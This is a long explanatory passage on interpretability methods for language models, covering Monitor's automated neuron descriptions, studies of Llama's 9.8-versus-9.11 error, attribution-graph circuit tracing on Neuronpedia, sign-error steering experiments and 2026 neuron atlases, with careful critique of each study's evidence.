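Candidates for the same neuron could get very different scores. For one neuron in the last layer, a vague candidate about technical or context-specific words scored 0.04, while one that listed word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

A neuron in Llama passes one sum through a fixed function and multiplies the result by a second sum, so its activation can be far below or far above zero. Choi and colleagues therefore described both extremes. For example, one neuron's activation was most negative for text about the Pacific Northwest and most positive for mentions of the east.

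The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A person who described 100 neurons for comparison spent 3.6 minutes on each, and at that rate, describing every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours.

That person was one of the paper's authors, chosen because their descriptions scored higher than those of three other experts. This author could check each description with the simulator and revise it, and wrote about three per neuron. On fresh excerpts, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. The simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have favoured the automated ones, so Choi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a general-purpose model. Both scores fell, but the automated descriptions still did better, at 0.38 against 0.34.

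This is good evidence that the program describes neurons about as well as a careful person, although it had 25 attempts at each neuron and the person had three. However, a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in activations. Most of the excerpts used for scoring activated the neuron strongly, so the scores might not reveal that a neuron described as responding to Bible verses also responds moderately to many other things. The dog channel that Yosinski and colleagues examined, for example, also responded to flowers.

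### Finding the neurons behind a reply

Raw activations are hard to compare across neurons, because some neurons routinely reach values that others never do. So Monitor divides each activation by an extreme value for that neuron, which only about 1 in 100,000 of its activations exceed. It uses a separate extreme value for negative activations. For example, if one neuron has an activation of 4 and an extreme value of 8, its score is 0.5. If another has an activation of 0.6 and an extreme value of 0.5, its score is 1.2, so it ranks higher despite its smaller activation.

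This scaling avoids a problem with Summit's maps, where channels that were active for every image looked important. But a high score only means the activation is unusual for that neuron, not that it affected the reply.

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) used Monitor on 54 prompts about moral questions and worked out from its source code which neurons appear by default. The list includes only activations beyond a neuron's extreme values, and it leaves out neurons whose descriptions the program doesn't flag as interesting. It covers the model's reply as well as the prompt, so a neuron can appear because it responded to an answer the model had already written. In that case, its activation there can't have caused the answer.

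Attribution mode is better suited to finding causes. The user selects one word or word fragment in the reply, and Monitor uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to it. The user has to choose the fragment carefully. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models often process 9.11 as three pieces: "9", a point and "11". The answer 9.8 shares the first two. An engineer who wants to know why the model answered 9.11 rather than 9.8 should select "11", because selecting "9" would rank the neurons that support either answer.

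Even after filtering, each of Dasdan and colleagues' prompts brought up between 35,416 and 80,809 neurons, far too many to read through. To make the list manageable, Monitor uses GPT-4o-mini to shorten the neurons' descriptions. Another program then groups descriptions with similar meanings, and GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group. This still left 286 to 755 groups per prompt. Neurons in the same group needn't be connected to each other or push the reply in the same direction.

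Dasdan and colleagues measured how prominent ethics was in the lists by searching the descriptions for words such as "moral" and "harm". About 5% of the neurons they kept had a match. The first match typically ranked third for versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and ninth for the other prompts. They point out that finding out how much these neurons influenced the model's verdict would require an intervention, because neither the share nor the rank shows this.

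To run an experiment in Monitor, the user types a phrase such as "Bible verses". The program searches the neuron descriptions for matches and holds the matching neurons' activations at a chosen level, such as zero. This is much easier for a non-specialist than picking neurons by number, but any error in the descriptions carries over into the experiment.

### The Bible and 9.11

Llama often answers 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Meng and colleagues used this mistake as one of their main examples. The default list of active neurons included groups related to the September 11 attacks (9/11) and to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). Attribution mode also showed neurons related to Bible verses.

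These groups suggest that the model may put 9.11 higher because it treats the numbers as Bible verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in a chapter, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in a calendar. The gravity neurons don't fit this explanation, because gravity is commonly associated with 9.8 but gives no reason to think that 9.11 is larger. A theme can therefore easily appear in the list without explaining the answer.

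Meng and colleagues then tested the model on 1,280 comparisons while setting different neurons to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 chosen at random | 54% to 57% |
| 500 for Bible verses | 76% |
| A combined set | 79% in their table, 77% in their text |

Setting the Bible neurons to zero removed nearly half of the errors. If the 1,280 comparisons were independent, chance would shift a result near 55% by less than 3 percentage points in most repeats, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The two figures for the combined set differ by less than 3 points, and by either one, the combined set did little better than the Bible neurons alone.

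This is stronger evidence than anything in the ActiVis or Summit papers, because the researchers used the display to form an explanation, changed the neurons involved and compared the effect with that of removing 500 random neurons. This control rules out the possibility that removing any 500 neurons would help.

But random neurons are a weak control, because most neurons do little on any one prompt. Even Dasdan and colleagues' longest list included fewer than 18% of the model's neurons, so most of a random 500 would probably have had little effect anyway. A fairer control would use 500 neurons with equally high attribution but unrelated descriptions. If removing those also raised accuracy to around 76%, the original neurons' connection to the Bible would not explain the improvement.

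The description "Bible verses" may also be too narrow. Choi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Monitor, report that some "bible" neurons were active for text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that superposition, in which a model stores several concepts in the same neurons, might be the cause. The neurons that mattered here might respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, including section numbers and software versions. Bible verses would then be just the most common example in the text used to produce the descriptions.

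They also caution that neurons with high attribution can have activations below the extreme range, where the descriptions might not fit. The Bible neurons came up in attribution mode and not in the default list, so this may be what happened here.

A more specific test would separate pairs that decimal order and verse order rank the same way, such as 9.2 and 9.8, from pairs they rank differently, such as 9.8 and 9.11. If the Bible neurons push the model towards verse order, removing them should improve its answers only on the second kind of pair. An equal improvement on both kinds would suggest that the neurons were interfering with comparisons in some more general way.

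Monitor's users can reach similar explanations much faster than they can check them. A commenter on Transluce's launch letter described asking Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry". Llama answered zero. Monitor displayed groups of neurons for currency and Indian cities, which the commenter connected with "Rs", an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The explanation might be right, but the comment describes only one question and no attempt to suppress unrelated neurons for comparison.

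### Repairing the same error through attention

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, also studied Llama's mistake in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 but traced it to the format of the prompt. The model always answered wrongly when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, but always correctly when the question was simply followed by "Answer:". Llama's usual chat format also led to errors.

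Sandoval's repair changed the model's attention instead of its neurons. Each of the 32 layers has 32 attention heads, and each head calculates how much every word should draw on the words before it. The experiment had three steps:

1. Run the model on the format that works and save the attention in layer 10.
2. Run the model on the "Q:" format and replace its layer-10 attention with the saved version.
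3. Let the later layers continue from there and check the answer.

The model then answered correctly. Transplanting attention in the opposite direction made the working format fail. Replacing the attention in layers 9 or 11 did not fix the error. Replacing everything in a layer, including its neurons, produced gibberish.

If these results hold up, something in layer 10's attention can determine the answer to this question. The more detailed claims are much less secure because the paper contradicts itself about how many heads the repair needs. According to the introduction, it needs all 32, and no smaller set has even partial success. According to the abstract, any eight even-numbered heads are enough, and seven always fail. A figure caption reports 100% success for even-numbered heads used one at a time, but a table reports 0% for a single head.

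There is also no obvious reason for even-numbered heads to share a function. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their numbers are only labels, so swapping heads 0 and 1, along with their weights, would not change the model's output.

Sandoval describes testing every combination of up to 16 even heads and every combination of up to 16 odd heads, with 50 trials each. Those 131,070 combinations would take about 6.6 million runs. Sandoval reports a total computing time of four to five hours, processing one prompt at a time, which would require more than 360 runs per second. Either the experiment was much smaller than described or the reported time is wrong.

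#### One question repeated a thousand times

The paper reports that the repair succeeded in all 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But Sandoval ran the model at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely next piece of text, so repeating the same prompt with the same settings should give the same answer every time. The 1,000 trials are therefore closer to a single observation, and they don't test how well the repair works on other questions.

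Some of the error rates are also puzzling. With deterministic settings, identical runs should all be right or all be wrong, but the paper gives the chat format's error rate as 95% in one place and 100% in others. In a comparison with other models, Sandoval ran each model ten times, which allows only multiples of 10%, but the results include 5%, 25%, 85% and 95%.

Only five pairs of numbers provide evidence about whether the error and its repair are general:

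| Pair | Larger number | Later as a verse | Answer in the "Q:" format | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | wrong | right |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 8.7 | 8.12 | right | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.85 | right | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 3.4 | 3.25 | right | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 10.9 | 10.11 | wrong | wrong |

Two of the five pairs produced the error, and the transplant repaired one of them, so the evidence for the repair comes from a single question. An appendix nevertheless describes four of the five pairs as successful.

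The table also doesn't fit the Bible explanation well. In all five pairs, the smaller decimal would come later if the numbers were Bible verses, yet the model got three pairs right. Both failures involved a number ending in .11. Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that verse order alone doesn't determine which comparisons the model gets wrong.

Sandoval also used logit lens to find where the right and wrong runs diverge. This method estimates what the model would write next if it stopped at a given layer. The paper measures the model's support for the right answer, 9.8, by its support for the first piece, "9". But if the model splits 9.11 the way *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes, that answer also starts with "9", so the measure can't distinguish the two answers.

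In another appendix, the "Q:" format is the prompt that works, but in the rest of the paper it is one that fails. Anyone trying to reproduce the experiment would first need to find out which is correct. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the repair, although Llama is publicly available and checking whether the format matters would be easy.

Sandoval also tried changing neurons, using Monitor's code to help find candidates. Sandoval selected eight neurons that were more active in the chat format than in the working one, then pushed them towards their values in the working format. This never corrected the answer. In the Bible experiment, Meng and colleagues removed 500 neurons and chose them by their descriptions, so Sandoval's result isn't a failed replication of it.

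### Does Llama know which number is bigger?

Neither study establishes how the model compares decimals when it answers correctly. Some research on simpler numbers suggests that language models store numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, examined an earlier Llama model with 8 billion weights. When the model added several numbers and got the total wrong, usually only one digit was wrong, often in the tens or hundreds. A model that stored each number as a single approximate quantity would be more likely to be off by one or two.

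Levy and Geva trained simple programs, called probes, to read numbers from the model's internal state. Probes that read a number digit by digit got every digit right 91% of the time, while probes that treated it as a single quantity were right less than 1% of the time. The digit-by-digit probes placed each digit at one of ten positions around a circle.

Levy and Geva also changed these digits and observed the effect on the output. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should add 5 to it, wrapping around after 9, so changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random replacement would be correct 0.1% of the time. This shows that the model uses the digit representation to some extent, though they allow that it may have others.

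Their experiments covered only whole numbers, and they left fractions to future work. Digit-by-digit storage also doesn't explain the 9.11 error on its own. A model that correctly lined up the digits would compare the 8 in 9.8 with the first 1 in 9.11 and choose 9.8. The error could come from treating "11" as a single piece and comparing it with "8", which is the explanation in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, made this mistake when asked to compare 9.11 and 9.8 step by step. The model wrote that 11 is greater than 8 and concluded that .11 must be greater than .8.

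This can't be the whole explanation for Llama, because Sandoval's table includes three correct answers where it predicts errors. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the calculation that produced its answer. But the Qwen example shows that the error has an arithmetical explanation that doesn't involve verses or dates.

Other associations can interfere too. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) tested whether models confuse numbers that are close in value with numbers that look alike. One question asked whether 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to a required concentration of 785. The answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785. On three-digit questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose the lookalike 36.86% of the time on average, more than any other model in the study.

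The model may even contain the right comparison and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Its answers were right 55.06% of the time, barely better than guessing, but a probe could read the right order from its internal state 94.81% of the time. The probes show that the information was present, not that the model used it, and the researchers did not test pairs like 9.8 and 9.11. Still, Llama may work out the right order of such pairs before something else, such as Bible neurons or an unhelpful prompt format, overrides it.

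### Why different repairs can work

A simple calculation shows how removing Bible neurons and transplanting attention could both correct the same answer without revealing what was mainly responsible for it. Suppose that the model answers 9.11 whenever the following total is above zero:

total = piece comparison + verse neurons + prompt format − decimal comparison

The piece comparison mistakenly treats "11" as larger than "8". Suppose it contributes 3, the verse neurons and the prompt format contribute 2 each, and the correct decimal comparison subtracts 6. The total is then 3 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 1, so the model answers 9.11.

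| Change | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.11 |
| Set the verse neurons to zero | −1 | 9.8 |
| Remove the effect of the format | −1 | 9.8 |
| Strengthen the decimal comparison by 2 | −1 | 9.8 |

All three changes correct the answer, but none of them alters the piece comparison, which contributes most to the mistake. Someone who tried only the first change might blame the Bible for the error, while someone who tried only the second might blame the format. Each would have found a real influence on the answer, but the error in this example requires both, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause.

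In the real model, the influences could also act through one another. Layer 10 comes before most of the model's layers, so transplanted attention can change the activations of thousands of later neurons, possibly including those with Bible descriptions. A researcher could check this by transplanting the attention and measuring whether the Bible neurons' contribution falls. Applying both repairs to the same large set of comparisons would show whether they correct the same errors or different ones.

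Transplanting activations from a successful run is particularly hard to interpret because it carries over whatever the earlier layers computed. It can show where the difference between two runs is still reversible, but not where it began. Sandoval found a large difference between the formats in layer 6, well before the layer where the repair worked.

Training can also repair number errors without explaining them. When Yuchi and colleagues trained Llama on comparisons in mixed notation, its accuracy rose from 55.06% to 96.44%. *Benford's Curse* (2025) describes removing another group of neurons, late-layer ones that strongly favour particular digits. This again corrected only some of the wrong numerical answers.

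*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) is more careful about what an intervention can establish. It finds that models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m using rough cues from the numbers and the units, rather than converting them to the same scale. Experiments that changed the models' internal states supported this explanation, but the paper acknowledges that its results don't uniquely identify the mechanism or rule out alternatives.

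There is better evidence for addition in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 by what they add to the model's running state, rather than by their descriptions. Setting those 28 to zero lowers accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 23.6%, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). When every other neuron in the layer was set to zero instead, the model still got 86% of its sums right, compared with 95% when no neurons were changed.

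Most errors in this second test involved larger numbers, which suggests that some other neurons in the layer help with those. Still, the two tests together show that addition depends heavily on the 28 neurons and much less on the rest of the layer. Removing the Bible neurons provides only one side of this evidence. The other side would come from activating them on comparisons that Llama normally gets right and checking whether it starts to put the numbers in verse order.

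## Circuit viewers on Neuronpedia: tracing influence from prompt to answer

Monitor can list the neurons that contributed to an answer, but it can't show how they influenced one another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model might identify Texas and then its capital, or it might link Dallas directly to Austin. Neurons for Dallas, Texas and Austin could appear in the list in either case. Circuit tracing is meant to distinguish the two cases by graphing which units influenced which, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Summit's maps also showed connections, but each map combined a whole class of images and ended before the network's answer.

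Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, uses a method from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers.

### A stand-in for the neurons

A layer of a language model usually contains attention heads and a block of neurons that processes the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues thought that neurons often responded to too many unrelated concepts to be labeled, so they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce each block's output from the same input while keeping nearly all of its own units at zero. These units are the learned features that appear in the graph.

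In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the calculation is:

a₃ = f(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the input to the third block of neurons, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the features in the first three layers, and ŷ₃ is the imitation of the block's output. The transcoder learns the weights E and D, and f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between the imitation and the real output and a penalty for active features.

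The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each word or word fragment. When the researchers replaced the smaller model's neurons with 10 million features meant to imitate them, the modified model chose the same next word as the original for only about 50% of the test prompts. The original had completed all of these prompts correctly, but with less than 80% confidence.

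To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the stand-in at each layer and word by adding an error term, the difference between the real output and the imitation. They also hold attention (how much each word draws on the words before it) at its values from the original run. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error terms would produce this match however poor the imitation was, so it doesn't show that the features do the same calculation as the neurons.

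### From features to a pruned graph

With the attention fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum, so the program can split it into separate contributions. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features. Error terms and words in the prompt can also contribute.

Suppose that a Texas feature receives 3 from the word "Dallas" and 1 from an error term. The model's score for "Austin" receives 6 from the Texas feature, 3 from a feature for naming capitals and 1 directly from "Dallas". The program turns these numbers into shares and multiplies the shares along each path to the answer:

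- "Dallas" has 1/10 directly and 6/10 × 3/4 through Texas, a total of 0.55.
- The error term has 6/10 × 1/4 through Texas, or 0.15.

"Dallas" makes the smallest direct contribution to the answer, but its total influence is almost as large as the Texas feature's 0.6. When the shares are calculated without minus signs, a feature that pushed against the answer may rank as high as one that pushed for it.

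A full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to make up a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for one acronym had 236 nodes at a setting of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. Their score for how much of the important input the graph accounted for fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. A graph small enough to read may therefore leave out a good part of the calculation.

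### Building and testing a graph

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the open-source program behind Neuronpedia's viewer. Hanna and Piotrowski developed it as fellows at Anthropic. On Neuronpedia it requires no programming, and in late 2025 it could draw graphs for two small open models, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The user works through these steps:

1. Type a prompt. The program traces back from up to ten of the most likely next words.
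2. Adjust the pruning until the graph is small enough to read.
3. Click on a feature to see what most affects it, what it most affects, its top-activating examples and the words it makes more or less likely.
4. Label the feature and pin it to a smaller graph.
5. Group features that seem to do the same job into one box, called a supernode.
6. Change the activations of chosen features and run the model again.

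Only the last step tests the graph against the real model. Hanna and colleagues demonstrated this step with the question about Dallas. They found a group of Texas features in Gemma's graph and a group of California features in a second graph for a question about Oakland. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the activations of the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value. Gemma's top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%), and Austin fell to 9%.

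This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce the capital of California. But a feature's activation is never negative in normal use, and a strong enough California signal might produce "Sacramento" even if the model normally found capitals by another route. Setting the Texas features to zero and changing nothing else would test more directly whether Gemma needs them to answer "Austin".

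### What the graph leaves out

Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing software, with the letters scrambled. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, which are often the ones people most want to explain.

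Holding the attention fixed creates another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. In one example, Claude correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question and to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but it didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this gap made the graph essentially useless.

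The graph also shows only active features. A model may attempt an answer because something suppressed a "can't answer" feature, but that feature won't appear unless the user suspects its role and adds it. Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general.

Finally, the stand-in may take different steps from the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another through several layers. The cross-layer version gave a shorter graph that did not show this reinforcement. If the reinforcement also happens in the model, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful to the model.

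Tests on the real model gave mixed results. When the researchers removed one feature and measured the change in another, the effects correlated at 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. A feature's total influence on the answer also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation did, so the graphs improve on a list of active units. But when the researchers made the same change in the stand-in and the real model, the results were similar one layer later and diverged more with each further layer.

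### Circuits in the model's own neurons

Tracing the neurons themselves avoids the error terms, because there is no imitation to correct. Most researchers had assumed this would require far too many neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had used the wrong values. A block of neurons mixes its activations to form its output, and earlier studies had treated the mixed values as the neurons. Using the activations before mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

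They tested this on the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the neurons by attribution, kept only the top ones working and set the rest to their averages. The score was the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remained:

(circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

If the full model favours "are" by 4, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the fully averaged model by 0, the score is 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging only the top neurons. A circuit that contains everything important should score close to 1 on the first test and close to 0 on the second.

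Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than learned features did when the researchers used a common attribution method that averages gradients over several steps. The researchers then switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the gap with learned features closed.

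The main comparison tested only simple grammar and used one public set of learned features, which were not cross-layer. Ameisen and colleagues had reported worse results for neurons than for their transcoders, but they had first set weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had run the simpler comparison, which uses the same tracing method and keeps all the neurons.

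Neuron circuits still have some of the same problems. RelP also holds attention fixed, so a neuron graph can't explain why information moved from one word to another. A short list of neurons also doesn't guarantee a simple graph. When the researchers tested connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to score over 80% on the first test. The neuron atlases of 2026 address the separate question of whether each neuron has a clear function.

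#### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next traced 50 questions about state capitals in the chat version of the same model. For the Dallas question, attribution picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

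They then took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution, in layer 23, and tested it on all 50 questions. Its automatic description was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. In most of the 50 questions, changing this one neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

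The result fits a model that first finds the state and then looks up its capital, with the neuron helping in the second step. On its own, the result would also fit a model that stores Dallas's state and that state's capital separately and outputs one when it can't output the other. The experiment with the Texas group makes this second explanation less likely, because changing the state changed which capital the model named. Repeating the test with other neurons of similarly high attribution would show how unusual the layer 23 neuron is.

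### Labelling graphs automatically

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a researcher can take one to two hours to label and group the units in a graph. Experts also mislabel units. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features against every sum of two numbers up to 99, and found many errors. For example, they had taken one feature to mean "the total ends in 5", but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

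*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for neuron circuits. It gives each neuron two profiles. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. It then groups neurons that are similar in both profiles, combining the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

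One language model then writes labels for each group and another scores them, as with Monitor's neuron descriptions. The score here is the correlation between predicted and actual contributions rather than activations. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, although the actual contributions are still estimated from gradients.

For eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the average scores were:

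| Labels written by | Effect of the prompt on the group | Effect of the group on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| A language model | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The comparison favors the language model because it counts only the highest-scoring of the model's 20 attempts at each label. The sample is also small, with eight groups from one circuit.

Removing groups gives a better check. The model normally answered the Dallas question with "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Removing the group labelled as the first word of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed one at a time, even though they had all passed the attribution threshold.

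Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, giving GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, short descriptions of a graph's features and asking it to group them. This cost about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features. To compare its groups with those in 15 graphs annotated by people, they gave a language model a group's description and asked which of ten features belonged to the group. The language model was right 81% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups when these were about as large as the human ones, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random groups. On a second test, which involved identifying the texts that would activate a group's features, the human and AI groups both scored about 82%.

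The first test may underrate the human groups because it gives higher scores to groups of features with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 mini grouped features by their descriptions. People sometimes group features that look unrelated but play the same role in one prompt. For instance, Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

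Patel and colleagues also used 100 questions that required an intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas question. GPT-5 mini found a group for that step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's activations made that answer more likely. However, the labels were too coarse to show how the model worked on arithmetic.

Because labelling takes few resources, researchers can also use labels to search for graphs worth a closer look. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs, had another model pick out ten and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma was given the start of a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" and added "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence hadn't mentioned water, and Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that Gemma was planning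 ahead, but it may instead have simply associated "North Fork" with rivers. Only an intervention could show which explanation is right.

### Does finding the location mean finding the cause?

Language models sometimes do a long calculation correctly except for one plus or minus sign. Qwen-2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83 for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix because it wrote one minus instead of a plus. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used errors like this to test whether knowing where a model chooses a sign is enough to change that sign. They measured the contributions of whole layers and attention heads rather than those of learned features in an attribution graph.

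They collected 1,528 solutions with sign errors and 1,725 correct ones from five models, all for problems on 4×4 determinants or integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured how much higher the model scored the sign it had written than the opposite sign. These scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of the written sign by about 2.7.

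In most cases the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The neurons in a few late layers, such as layers 77 and 79 in Llama-3.3-70B, usually had the largest attributions. In Phi-4, the biggest single contributor was an attention head in layer 36, which appeared to add 2.9 logits to the lead on determinants and 4.0 on integrals.

#### What removal changed

Removing that head lowered Phi's lead by at most 0.46 logits, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment. They tested 5 to 12 heads in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, and removing a single head never flipped a sign. Attention may still play some part, since removing several of Gemma's heads together flipped 5 of 73 signs on integrals.

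The researchers removed only a "minus" signal from the layers of neurons. This signal is a particular combination of values in the model's running state. Removing it from one layer had little effect outside Llama. Removing it from five chosen layers of Llama cut the average lead on integrals from 14.6 logits to 7.5 but flipped only 1 of 21 signs. On determinants, it flipped 41 of 192 signs, while removing it from five random layers flipped an average of 11.5.

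The researchers then subtracted the minus signal at up to three times the basic strength. The table shows how many errors peaked late and how many incorrect and correct minus signs in the solutions with errors flipped at the highest strength.

| Model | Late peak, determinants | Late peak, integrals | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 70% | 39% | 54% |
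| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 100% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 97% | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 100% | 28% | 37% |

A random change of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so general damage can't explain these results. But the intervention removed minus signs whether or not they were wrong. When Llama's determinants were correct, it still flipped 131 of 138 minus signs and none of the 72 plus signs.

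Phi peaked late more consistently than any other model but hardly responded. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this before scoring the final set of problems. They point to Phi's large leads, with a median of 17.8 logits on determinants, and to the roughly 15 layers that contribute to them. Suppose 15 layers each add 1.2 logits, for a lead of 18. Removing five leaves a lead of 12, which still means odds of more than 160,000 to 1. An engineer who removed any five layers would therefore see no change in the answer, even though all 15 help cause it.

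They also suggest that layers that always push towards minus are easier to steer than layers that strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. Llama doesn't fit this well, because its layer 79 is the second type and Llama had the highest flip rate on integrals.

The study's measure of location is rather loose. The last quarter of Phi's network spans ten layers, and four of the five models also peaked late when they wrote the correct sign in simple subtractions. For Phi's determinants, removing the minus signal from the layers chosen by attribution lowered the lead by 0.19 logits on the final set, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70 on average, so attribution may have missed the layers that mattered most for this test. Phi's results are good evidence that high attribution doesn't guarantee control, but weaker evidence that a precisely located circuit can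 be impossible to steer.

#### The case for circuit tracing

Defenders of circuit tracing had answered this kind of criticism before the sign study appeared. In a 2025 report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers then need to test with interventions. By then, several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models. Ameisen and colleagues add that a mechanism can be important without being necessary, because several mechanisms often work in parallel. Phi's 15 layers may be an example.

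This is a fair defence of researchers who run the tests, but it doesn't cover a visitor to Neuronpedia who labels a plausible path without testing it. The tests can also make a graph look more accurate than it is, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The experiments on state capitals are more persuasive, because researchers could predict from the labels both that the answer would change and what the new answer would be.

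## Neuron atlases of 2026: does each neuron have a describable job?

Monitor and Neuronpedia attach a short label to each neuron or feature. A wrong label misleads the user even when the activation and the attribution are right. Until recently, most researchers doubted that a typical neuron could have a correct short label. In October and November 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued that this view was too pessimistic. Goodfire also published an online atlas of neurons.

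### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, the image classifier behind Summit's maps. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A user who saw this neuron active would not know which of the two the network had detected.

Many researchers explained such neurons with the theory of superposition. According to this theory, a network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Here is how two neurons could store three concepts:

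| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Clock | −0.5 | −0.87 |

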